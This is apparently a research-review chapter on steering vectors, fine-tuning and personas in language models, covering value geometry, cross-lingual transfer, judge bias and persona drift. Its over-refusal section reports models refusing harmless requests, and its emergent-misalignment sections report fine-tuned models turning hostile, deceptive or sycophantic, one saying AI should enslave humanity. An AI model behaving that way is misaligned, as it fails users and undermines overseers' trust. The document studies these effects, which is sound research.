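Meaning may matter more for values than for habits such as giving examples. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering vectors for 20 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten, form the circle in his theory. The theory places neighboring values 18 degrees apart, so the expected similarity between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. The vectors were built and tested with 200 pairs of answers per value. The table shows the rank correlations between their expected and actual similarities for Qwen3.5-9B, where 1 would be a perfect match.

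| Source of the vectors | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference of means on separated features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Three methods that optimize the vector for its effect on answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The circular pattern is partly there, but it is weaker in the instruct model, the kind that people use. It also depends on the method, since vectors optimized to change answers showed almost no trace of it, although they still moved the target value. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of means raised the share of answers that matched the target value by 17.6 percentage points, compared with 6.0 to 7.5 for the optimized vectors. Abootorabi and colleagues describe the two families of methods as about equally effective at moving the target value, which fits their Qwen results but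 not these Llama results.

Some of the match could come from the examples, since one argument can express several values and so contribute to neighboring vectors. When the researchers favored examples that expressed only one value, the correlations fell but remained significant for the methods that had found the circle.

They also steered toward each value and tested the other 19. With the methods that recovered the circle, neighboring values gained more than opposing ones. But they first subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average response, so these results are relative, and a vector that raised every value could still fit the pattern. A developer can expect a push toward benevolence to raise universalism more than power, but can't count on it to lower power.

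### Training for caution and refusing harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse similar-sounding harmless ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that much of this over-refusal comes from how the training replies are written.

Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. The safe replies usually had two parts, a stock apology that declines the request and the reason for declining. They trained separate models on different versions of these replies. The table shows how often the models then answered harmless requests that sound harmful, from the XSTest test, where higher is better, and two sets of harmful requests, where lower is better.

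| Training replies | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmless | Mistral 7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 39% | 2%, 2% | 49% | 1%, 0% |
| Apology only | 48% | 3%, 2% | 56% | 5%, 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2%, 6% | 75% | 4%, 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% | 83% | 6%, 8% |

Dropping the apology let Llama answer 71% of the harmless requests instead of 39%, with little loss of safety. Kim and Kim think models trained on the stock phrase learn to react to alarming words rather than to what the user wants. If so, much over-refusal is an accident of the training data and isn't needed for caution. However, both models answered a few more harmful requests, and Llama still refused at least one in five harmless ones. Commercial models also go through far more safety training than 256 examples, so the result may not apply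 to them.

Changes aimed at other traits can make a model refuse more or less often. In Arora and colleagues' study, changes aimed at honesty raised refusals and those aimed at creativity lowered them. Some researchers have proposed checking how closely a new steering vector aligns with the model's refusal direction, assuming that a small overlap leaves the safeguards intact. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this overlap and the effect on refusals in any of their three models. In the two Gemma models, most of the side effects on safety behaviors were separate from a general shift toward longer or shorter replies, while in Qwen that shift accounted for about 60% of them. A developer who wants to know whether a warmer assistant still refuses what it should has to test refusals on that model.

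### Emergent misalignment

The most extreme side effects so far come from training a model to do one narrow thing badly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, for instance, it said that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment and also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

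The broad misbehavior largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so fine-tuning on flawed code is not enough by itself to cause it.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect more widely. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 items. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the rise in the rate of misbehavior as a share of the room it had to rise:

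$$\Delta = \frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}$$

If a model misbehaved in 20% of replies before training and 60% after, the score would be 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviors | Sycophancy | Change in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | −4.1 |
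| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.223 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.116 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.005 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.173 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

The same data made some models refuse less and others refuse more, and size didn't predict which models would change most. Training on the same prompts with good replies had almost no effect, so the content of the replies matters. The results at the two ends of the table are less certain. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its failures may come from reduced ability. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the added adapter may have had little effect on it. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

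Their results show that one broad score can miss changes in specific behaviors. On the eight usual questions, models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers on average, compared with 20% for GPT-4o, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors.

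### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that models learn a representation of a badly behaved character during their original training, and that narrow training strengthens it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that such training amplified features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Steering a single feature could make an ordinary model misbehave in up to 62% of replies, or return a misaligned one almost to normal.

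*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it tests what happens without that representation. The researchers found a small set of directions that four unrelated subjects shared before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4%. The storage explanation predicts this kind of result.

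Another explanation is that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. The security course result supports this, since the code was the same and only its apparent purpose changed. The two explanations may describe the same process, with the implied intent determining which character the training strengthens. The form of the data also matters. Vetter and colleagues couldn't reliably produce the effect by training on human-written documents, but question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did produce it.

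Others look for the cause in the training process. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work showing that a model learns a broad change of character more easily than misbehavior confined to one subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes earlier explanations for relying on complicated and subjectively defined changes to a model's activations. It instead uses similarities in the base model's representations to examine whether the spread is unexpected. Domingues and colleagues point out that the competing explanations are based on different models, datasets and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against each other.

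Training data can have side effects even when it doesn't look bad the way insecure code does, so training a model to be warmer could have them too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* also cites an experiment in which outdated names for birds were enough to shift the identity a model presented. The good replies in Domingues and colleagues' controls, however, did little harm.

Adding harmless examples to the fine-tuning data doesn't reliably prevent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations could seem aligned on the standard questions but still give misaligned answers in settings that resembled the coding data.

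## Whether a change carries over to other languages

Developers often test a warmer assistant only in English, although the user with the café plan may write in Portuguese or Swahili. Whether that user notices the warmth depends partly on the method used to produce it. An English system prompt has to influence replies in another language, English training examples have to change what the model writes in languages they don't include, and a steering vector computed from English replies has to make the model's Swahili replies warmer too. Any of these can fail while the others succeed, so each needs its own test.

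### English instructions and replies in other languages

*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and Ergen, 2025) tested system prompts on three models in five languages. An automatic search found prompts that improved all the metrics by 5–10%, but those metrics covered accuracy and robustness, not values. SteerScope comes closer to measuring expressed traits. On its smaller model, English prompts kept their full effect in other languages, while other methods kept as little as 43% of theirs.

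Even a simple instruction can fail when the user writes in another language. In one example from *CLaS-Bench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B received a Russian message with the instruction "Respond in English" and replied in Russian. Adding a steering vector for English produced an English reply.

A developer without Korean-speaking testers might ask a model in English to answer as a native Korean speaker. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this gives the same advice as having the model write in Korean. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online forum. In one condition, the model read and answered the question in one of 12 languages, then translated its answer into English. In the other, it read the question in English and answered in English as if it were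 a native speaker of that language.

Won and Hu also had the models choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and taking a less direct route such as mediation. The table shows how often the models chose each.

| Action | Plain English | Native-speaker persona in English | Question in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Take a less direct route | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
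| Withdraw | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

The persona moved the models in the same direction as the other language did, but only about a third as far on confrontation and a quarter as far on the less direct route. A developer who used the persona as a substitute for the other language would therefore underestimate how much the advice changes with the language.

With the persona, replies also contained more words about friendship and support and had a more positive tone, so a test that counted friendly words would have scored them as warmer. But GPT-4o rated them as less attentive to people's feelings and less concrete.

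Some of the difference in tone could come from translation, because only the native-language replies were translated. Translating the replies can't explain the difference in the choice of action, since the models picked from fixed labels. The questions were machine-translated, so Won and Hu repeated the analysis with only the best-translated ones. The differences on confrontation and the less direct route kept their direction in all 12 languages. Won and Hu didn't compare either kind of reply with what real speakers would say, so we don't know whether either is more authentic.

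### Training in one language and testing in others

Fine-tuning in English can change a model's replies in other languages, including in unintended ways. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion toward animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general examples of helpful answers and another on 5,000 coding examples, all in English. They then asked both copies 114 questions in which animals' interests were at stake, 84 of them in languages other than English. The table shows the change in compassion score from before this fine-tuning, in percentage points.

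| Fine-tuning data | English questions | Questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | −23.8 | −15.7 |
| Code | +8.3 | +9.9 |

The side effect of the helpfulness data carried over to other languages almost completely: the model lost roughly 40% of its original score both in English and outside it. The drop in percentage points was smaller outside English because the model started lower there, at about 39% compared with 60%.

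The effect that carried over to other languages may have included more than a change in values. The model's score on control questions fell from 56% to 22% after the helpfulness training, which Seawell and colleagues acknowledge is consistent with a broad loss of ability. They also had only 3 to 10 questions for each language other than English, too few to rank the languages.

The same problem affects one of the few tests of a deliberately trained persona in other languages. In *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, Malíčková (2026) used fine-tuning and then DPO to turn Llama 3.1 8B into a blunt coach that answers excuses with short questions. For example, it answered "I am very tired" with "From what?" The source language was Slovak. Malíčková tried ten prompts in each of seven languages and counted the replies that ended in a question mark.

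| Language | Replies ending in a question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| English | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| French | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Italian | 1 of 10 | 0% to 45% |
| Slovak, German, Portuguese | 0 of 10 each | 0% to 31% |

The intervals calculated here from the published counts show that ten prompts are too few to establish much. Spanish scored twice as high as English, but a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time if the true rates were equal. A study would need about 42 prompts per language for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%. Even a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of 31%, about the rate observed in English.

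The gap between Spanish and Slovak is harder to attribute to chance, with a probability of about 1%. But the result is strange for a study of transfer, because the persona's main habit was missing in its supposed source language. Malíčková attributes the failures partly to linguistic distance and to how the model splits words into tokens. Linguistic distance does not explain the failure in Portuguese well, since Portuguese is closely related to Spanish. The persona's brevity carried over much more evenly, and replies averaged three to six words in every language.

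The training method may also matter. *CroCo* (2026) found that DPO on a model's own replies improved their general quality across languages, whereas standard SFT caused both tested models to lose some of what they had learned. The program that ranked the replies was trained only on English preferences. DPO uses only the order of two replies, so a program that scores replies too high in one language can still train the model correctly, as long as it ranks replies correctly within that language.

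*Donors and Recipients* (2025) examined how fine-tuning on one task or language affects others. The effect on another language depended more on that language than on the one used for training. If the same is true of warmth, a developer who has seen English training work in Spanish still knows little about whether it will work in Swahili.

### Vectors learned from Chinese data

Han and colleagues had already found that value vectors work in English and four other languages. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from Chinese instead, building dilemmas from topics in the newspaper *People's Daily*. Each dilemma has one action that upholds a value and one that goes against it. The 12 values come from a Chinese framework and include patriotism, rule of law, integrity and friendliness. Student reviewers checked the Chinese dilemmas and their translations into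 five languages.

For each value, Xu and colleagues computed an ordinary steering vector from the supporting and opposing actions. They added it at the half of the model's layers where the two sets' average activations differed most, but only when the current activation already pointed somewhat toward the value.

Steering vectors from the Chinese dilemmas raised support for the values in all five other languages tested. In the main comparison, which covers four languages, the models rated how closely the supporting action resembled their own choice. These ratings were apparently converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows each score before steering, with the change in parentheses.

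| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.02 (+5.56) | 93.69 (+3.21) | 90.18 (+5.95) | 89.56 (+6.66) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.03 (+2.44) | 88.97 (+1.82) | 91.78 (+0.34) | 87.34 (+0.44) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.53 (+4.47) | 88.52 (+4.06) | 87.02 (+5.49) | 81.69 (+18.12) |
| Mistral 7B | 63.55 (+19.85) | 88.06 (+3.50) | 79.55 (+10.21) | 91.36 (+1.82) |

The average gain was 5.87 points. Gains tended to be largest where the score started lowest, as with Mistral in Chinese, so a small gain may only mean the score had little room to rise. The differences in starting scores also matter to developers, because a vector that adds the same amount in every language would preserve them. In one dilemma about building resorts in a mountain county, Mistral rated the same pro-development action 0 out of 4 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

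The scores warrant some caution. One result for a competing method would put Llama above 100 in Russian. The model also saw only the supporting action when it gave its rating, so a vector that made it agree with anything would have raised the score. Steering also made replies to open-ended Chinese questions less harmful, which partly addresses this concern.

The method lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by at most half a point on three sets of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while a competing method lowered them by 5 to 7 points. MMLU is in English, so these results don't rule out the larger losses of relevance that SteerScope found for many methods in other languages. Support fell sharply once the strength exceeded 1. Xu and colleagues found that limit in Chinese and then used the same strength for every language.

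### How far the assistant persona differs between languages

Vectors from one language might work in another because the model represents the trait in the same way in both. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested this for the general persona of a helpful assistant in Qwen3-32B. They used 31 languages and repeated the same steps in each:

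1. GPT-5.6 Sol translated 50 questions and 30 role instructions, such as acting as a soldier or a shaman.
2. Qwen answered the questions in each role, and again with no role.
3. An LLM judge picked out the replies that fully played the role.
4. The researchers subtracted the average activation for those replies from the average without a role.

The result for each language $\ell$ is a direction $a_\ell$ that points from role-play toward the ordinary assistant, which they compared with the English one by cosine similarity:

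$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a_\ell \cdot a_{\text{English}}}{\lVert a_\ell\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{English}}\rVert}$$

Similarity averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Repeating the measurement gave 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so random variation can't explain most of the gap. The table groups the 30 other languages by their share of a large collection of web pages. Its second row uses the persona-vector method described earlier, which is closer to how a developer would build a vector for warmth.

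| | Over 1% of pages | 0.1% to 1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to English, assistant direction | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.577 |
| Similarity to English, persona vector | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.713 |
| Replies that fully played the role | 82% | 68% | 38% |

The last row suggests that translated role instructions also work less well in languages with little text online, unless the judge was worse at recognizing role-play in those languages. The directions still differed in the same way when Yoo and colleagues used every reply, regardless of the judge's verdict. Nobody checked the translations, and poor ones could contribute to the pattern. A shortage of text can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese had a similarity to English of only 0.62, even though it is common online and Qwen's developer is Chinese.

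A similarity of 0.378 is still well above chance, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero. A push of length 1 along the English direction moves an activation 0.91 along the Spanish direction and 0.38 along the Swahili one. If the effect depended only on this distance, the push would have to be about 2.6 times as strong to have its full effect in Swahili.

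The actual effects differed less than that. In a safety test in nine languages, steering strongly toward the assistant made replies safer by a similar amount whether it used the English direction or the language's own. When steering away from the assistant, the language's own direction weakened safety slightly more than the English direction did.

*PRISM* (2026) steered how three models use external tools, and also found that the similarity of steering directions across languages was a poor predictor of effect size. Ministral had the most similar directions across five languages but the smallest effects. When the direction came from another language, a Qwen model kept the full effect and a Llama model kept about half.

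Yoo and colleagues found that a threshold set in English for the cap on persona drift from *The Assistant Axis* doesn't suit other languages. On average, ordinary English replies would need no correction, but ordinary replies in all 30 other languages would. The correction would be largest in the languages with the least text online. A developer who adopts such a cap would need to set it separately for each language.

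Using several languages to build the vector may help. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that, on Gemma 3, a vector built from word lists in many languages was consistently better than one built from English lists at controlling sentiment in languages with fewer resources. The choice of languages could matter too, since *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found that vectors from some languages were more effective than vectors from others. On average, its vectors raised the rate of figurative language in other languages from 12.1% to 20.4%.

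### When the judge's scale depends on the language

These comparisons all assume that a score means the same thing in every language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested this in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) by giving eight automatic evaluators the same questions and replies in 23 languages, using professional human translations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the LLM judges' average scores differed by about half a point between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to score highest, and English, Italian and French lowest. The bias persisted in newer judges, and with Qwen3-32B it reached 1.28 points on one set of questions.

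As an invented example, suppose a test measures warmth, and a change really adds 0.8 points in both English and Hindi.

| | Before | After | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Hindi, judge adds 0.5 to every score | 3.5 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Hindi, judge also compresses differences by half | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

If the judge's only difference in Hindi is that it scores replies half a point higher, the measured gain is still correct, because the extra half point cancels out. But a developer who required a score of 4 would wrongly conclude that the change had worked better in Hindi. If the judge also compresses differences between scores, the change looks half as large in Hindi. Both problems are realistic, since Zhou and colleagues found that the spread of scores varied between languages, and that correcting each language's average removed only 60.9% of the gap in how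 many replies passed a fixed threshold.

The evaluators were much better at ranking two replies in the same language, usually choosing the right one more than 90% of the time. Having an evaluator compare Hindi replies from before and after a change is therefore a safer way to test whether the change worked in Hindi. This shows the direction of the change but not its size. Comparing a Hindi reply with an English one brings back the problem, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) treats such comparisons as a separate source of bias.

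A second test by Seawell and colleagues shows that a failed measurement can look like a failed transfer. On 67 English questions about moral uncertainty, the model trained on code scored 25.5 percentage points higher than the one trained on helpful answers. When the researchers added the same number of questions in Malay and Hindi, the overall gap disappeared. They concluded that the difference didn't carry over to other languages, and attributed this mainly to Hindi.

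But in that second run, the gap on the English questions was only 2.8 points, so most of the difference was already gone in English. The Hindi results are also hard to compare because the model trained on code answered Hindi questions in Hindi 60% of the time, compared with 23% for the other model, and both models' Hindi replies scored lower than their English ones. Before concluding that a change has failed in Hindi, a developer should check that it still works in English in the same run and that the replies are in Hindi.

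## Whether a change carries over to other tasks and longer conversations

Developers usually test a change with short questions, each in a new conversation. The user with the café plan may instead talk to the assistant for an hour, then ask it to compare leases and email a landlord. A more cautious manner could fade during the conversation, or it could appear in the assistant's writing but not in its actions.

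### Stated values and chosen actions

If a model's answers about its values predicted its choices, developers could check a change with a questionnaire. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared stated values with choices in seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. As Chen and Shen did for the Value Alignment Tax, the researchers had a language model write one action supporting and one opposing each of 56 values in 132 everyday settings, 14,784 actions in all. The seven models rated how much they agreed with each value and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions.

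The choice contradicted the stated view in 14% of cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5, with the other models in between. Shen and colleagues call the gap substantial, mainly because of a second score (F1) that ranged from 0.18 to 0.56 out of 1. That score depends on how well the two tasks agree about which values a model rejects, and it is lower because rejections made up only 20% to 30% of the answers. The percentages, however, make the models look more consistent, since a model that endorsed 80% of values at random in both tasks would still give matching answers 68% of the time.

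Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-3.5 also tended to contradict themselves in opposite ways, so no single correction to questionnaire scores would work for both. In 903 of its 1,106 contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value and then chose the action against it. GPT-3.5 did the reverse in 1,385 of its 1,421.

Some of the contradictions may come from the test items. In one item, a model rejected "social power" in the context of work in India, then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which many managers do without wanting power.

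Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruct models personality questionnaires and tasks borrowed from psychology. In one task, a model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and decided how many to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction predicted by research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-235B was the only model that did clearly better than chance.

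Han, Kocielnik and colleagues then prompted the models to be agreeable. Self-rated agreeableness rose sharply on the questionnaire, but in the dilemmas the models' readiness to adopt the user's opinion changed little, and not consistently across three versions of the prompt. Nobody could have predicted the models' choices in the dilemmas from their questionnaire answers. The researchers treat this as a failure of control, though a developer might be pleased, because an agreeable assistant isn't supposed to be sycophantic.

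### Training on survey answers alone

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Survey-to-Behavior*, tested whether training a model only to rate survey statements differently would also change its behavior. They used 594 statements about 20 values, each rated from 1 to 6. For one value at a time, they fine-tuned the model to give low ratings while keeping its usual ratings for the other 19. They also trained a control model on its own usual ratings, so any difference between the two comes from the lowered value, not from the training itself.

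The change carried over well to survey statements the models hadn't seen. Ratings for the target value fell by about two points on average, while ratings for other values moved by only 0.12 to 0.21.

The next test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labeled each post with the value most at stake and the verdicts expected from someone who holds that value strongly or weakly. The score is how far the model's verdict moved in the expected direction. It is roughly double the real shift because it counts both the probability lost by one verdict and the probability gained by another.

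The first figure in each table cell is the fall in survey ratings, and the second is the Reddit score in percentage points. Each of the six values shown had about 500 posts.

| Value lowered | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 1.80 / 5.3 | 1.32 / 34.4 | 2.23 / −6.4 |
| Concern for all people | 1.32 / 5.2 | 1.24 / 32.6 | 1.23 / 6.1 |
| Dependability | 2.12 / 5.4 | 1.54 / 16.4 | 1.74 / 1.3 |
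| Caring | 3.45 / 4.1 | 3.20 / 5.2 | 1.05 / 2.6 |
| Tolerance | 1.42 / −2.5 | 2.81 / −4.7 | 2.09 / 3.3 |
| Interpersonal conformity | 0.44 / −1.5 | 1.25 / −7.2 | 0.02 / 0.4 |
| Average of all 20 values | 2.03 / 2.9 | 2.24 / 11.4 | 1.87 / 0.9 |

All three models changed their survey answers by similar amounts, but only Qwen's verdicts changed much. The survey results also poorly predicted which verdicts would change. Qwen's rating for caring fell more than twice as far as its rating for personal security, but its verdicts on caring changed far less than its verdicts on personal security.

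Nie and colleagues explain some of the differences by how closely the statements matched the posts. The statements about dependability described keeping promises and being there for friends, which many of the posts were also about. The statements about interpersonal conformity described saying "please" and smiling at strangers, while the posts involved difficult relationships. This doesn't explain why Falcon's verdicts on personal security moved the wrong way, even though the statements were relevant and the model's ratings had dropped.

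The last test used 134 text adventure games in which players can lie, seize power or hurt other characters. Here the researchers changed several values at once and scored behavior so that a random player would get 100. On Qwen, lowering the values related to power and raising concern for others cut power-seeking from 128 to 102 and harm to other characters from 194 to 102, without lowering the game score. Qwen had more room to improve because it started out much worse than the other models. Falcon barely changed. On Llama, all four value profiles increased moral violations, including the profile meant to reduce them.

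Survey training can therefore change behavior, but a developer who saw only the survey results would have expected it to work about equally well on all three models.

### Narrow and broad changes

A change can also carry over too little or too far. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, July 2026) compared how far the effects of prompting, steering and DPO carried over in Gemma 3 12B. The paper used each method to try to make the model answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The questions had more than one defensible answer, such as the nationality of a person with two passports. All three methods moved the model's answers toward those it gives in the target language in at least eight of nine tests.

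Manev then asked 50 questions per language about everyday life. One was what to do with a dozen empty plastic bottles, which a German would take back to the shop for the deposit. The unchanged model picked the local option 32.7% of the time. Prompting raised this to 86.0%, steering raised it to 33.3% (one more question out of 150), and DPO left it at 32.7%.

The comparison favors the prompt because telling the model to adopt the worldview and "behavioral expectations" of a typical person living in the country comes close to describing the test. The steering vectors and DPO training used pairs of factual answers, which contained nothing about bottles or dinner times. Some of the difference in results must therefore come from the information each method was given.

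A second DPO version supports this reading. Manev trained it on the everyday questions and tested it on the facts. The answers moved the intended way in all nine tests, though the shift was statistically significant in only two. Steering can also carry over to new settings. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks at a time from a varied pool of 6,000, and found a direction in its activations that predicted the choices. They then gave the model six other personas and steered with the same direction, adding it to one task in a pair and subtracting it from the other. As they varied the steering from strongly against a task to strongly toward it, the chance that the model picked that task rose from about 5% to about 95%.

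However, the same vector had different effects under different personas. In replies to open-ended prompts, it appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. A developer who ships one steering vector for several personas would need to test it with each.

For a broad change, such as a warmer manner on every subject, these results favor a prompt that describes the whole manner, or training examples that cover many kinds of conversation. For a narrow change, such as more caution only about leases, DPO on closely matched pairs looks safer, since it disturbed Gemma's answers to ordinary factual questions the least. Steering was the worst choice for narrow changes. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector did broad damage, worsening the answers about 182 ordinary subjects and improving 36. Narrow training data doesn't guarantee a narrow effect either, since models that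 learned to write insecure code became hostile on other subjects.

### Long conversations

A system prompt stays at the start of a conversation while the text after it grows. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to a prompted persona over more than 100 rounds. They had seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were a series of ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. At ten points they asked separate test questions, with the conversation so far as context.

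The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when users asked for practical help. The models drifted back toward how they answer without a persona rather than becoming erratic. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the persona's replies from ordinary ones. Larger models kept more of the persona, but even the largest lost some of it.

Fading isn't always bad, because the personas had at first made the models more willing to answer unsafe questions, and that effect shrank too as the conversations went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, answered a question about causing pain at the start but refused it after 102 rounds.

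More than 99.99% of the chatbot conversations in one large public collection are shorter than that, but drift can begin early. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

A model can also drift away from its default persona. *The Assistant Axis* tested models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with a second model playing the user. With no system prompt, the tested models stayed close to their usual persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. Practical requests thus seem to pull a model toward its default persona, and emotional ones away from it. If so, an assistant prompted to be warm could become more businesslike while comparing leases, and a test on one kind of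 conversation wouldn't show how the model behaves in the other.

Repeating the instructions helps. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. Every four turns, four models rated the student on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire.

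| Reminder added during the conversation | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| Two sentences pointing back to the persona | 22–27% |
| The full persona description | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the symptoms that had drifted | 87% |

None of the reminders stopped the drift, and giving them only after drift appeared worked no better than giving them on a fixed schedule. The 87% figure probably overstates how well the last method works, because the model that wrote those instructions was given the ratings for each symptom and could tailor the instructions to them. The same ratings determined the result.

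Leins and colleagues left out a mild version of the persona because earlier work had found that it barely drifted. A modest change, such as slightly more caution, may therefore last longer than a strong persona, although nobody has shown this for caution.

Much less is known about the other tools. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes the same fading in a persona supplied as a fixed vector of learned numbers instead of text, so replacing the prompt with a vector does not by itself prevent it. There is reason to expect a trained persona to last, because fine-tuning affects every token, but Maiya and colleagues tested theirs only with single messages and one follow-up reply. Leins and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning on whole conversations cut inconsistency by over 55%, which suggests that training can help when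 persistence is the goal. No published test seems to follow prompted, trained and steered versions of the same persona through dozens of turns.

### Values in agent tasks

An agent is a model that chooses actions step by step, such as searching files or sending messages. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested whether a prompted persona affects an agent's choices the same way across tasks. They built three text games with identical rules but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. At each step, the model could read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b played 1,890 sessions with ten personas, such as "methodical" or "hands-on".

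The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models talked most in the medical story and read most in the computer one, even when this didn't help them win. Personas did matter within a single game, where a program could identify the correct persona from ten options 32% of the time. When the program learned from one game and was tested on another, its accuracy was 10.4%, compared with 10% for guessing.

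Personas that named concrete actions carried over better. One persona was described as learning through "conversation" and "discussion". When Wang and colleagues rewrote the description without those words, the correlation between the persona's effects in different games fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The rewrite used phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", so obscure language may partly explain the drop. A second persona showed a similar drop, from 0.86 to 0.37. For the café assistant, "ask the user before sending any message" will therefore probably carry over better than "be careful". Even so, when Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions one type, how far it complied still depended on the story.

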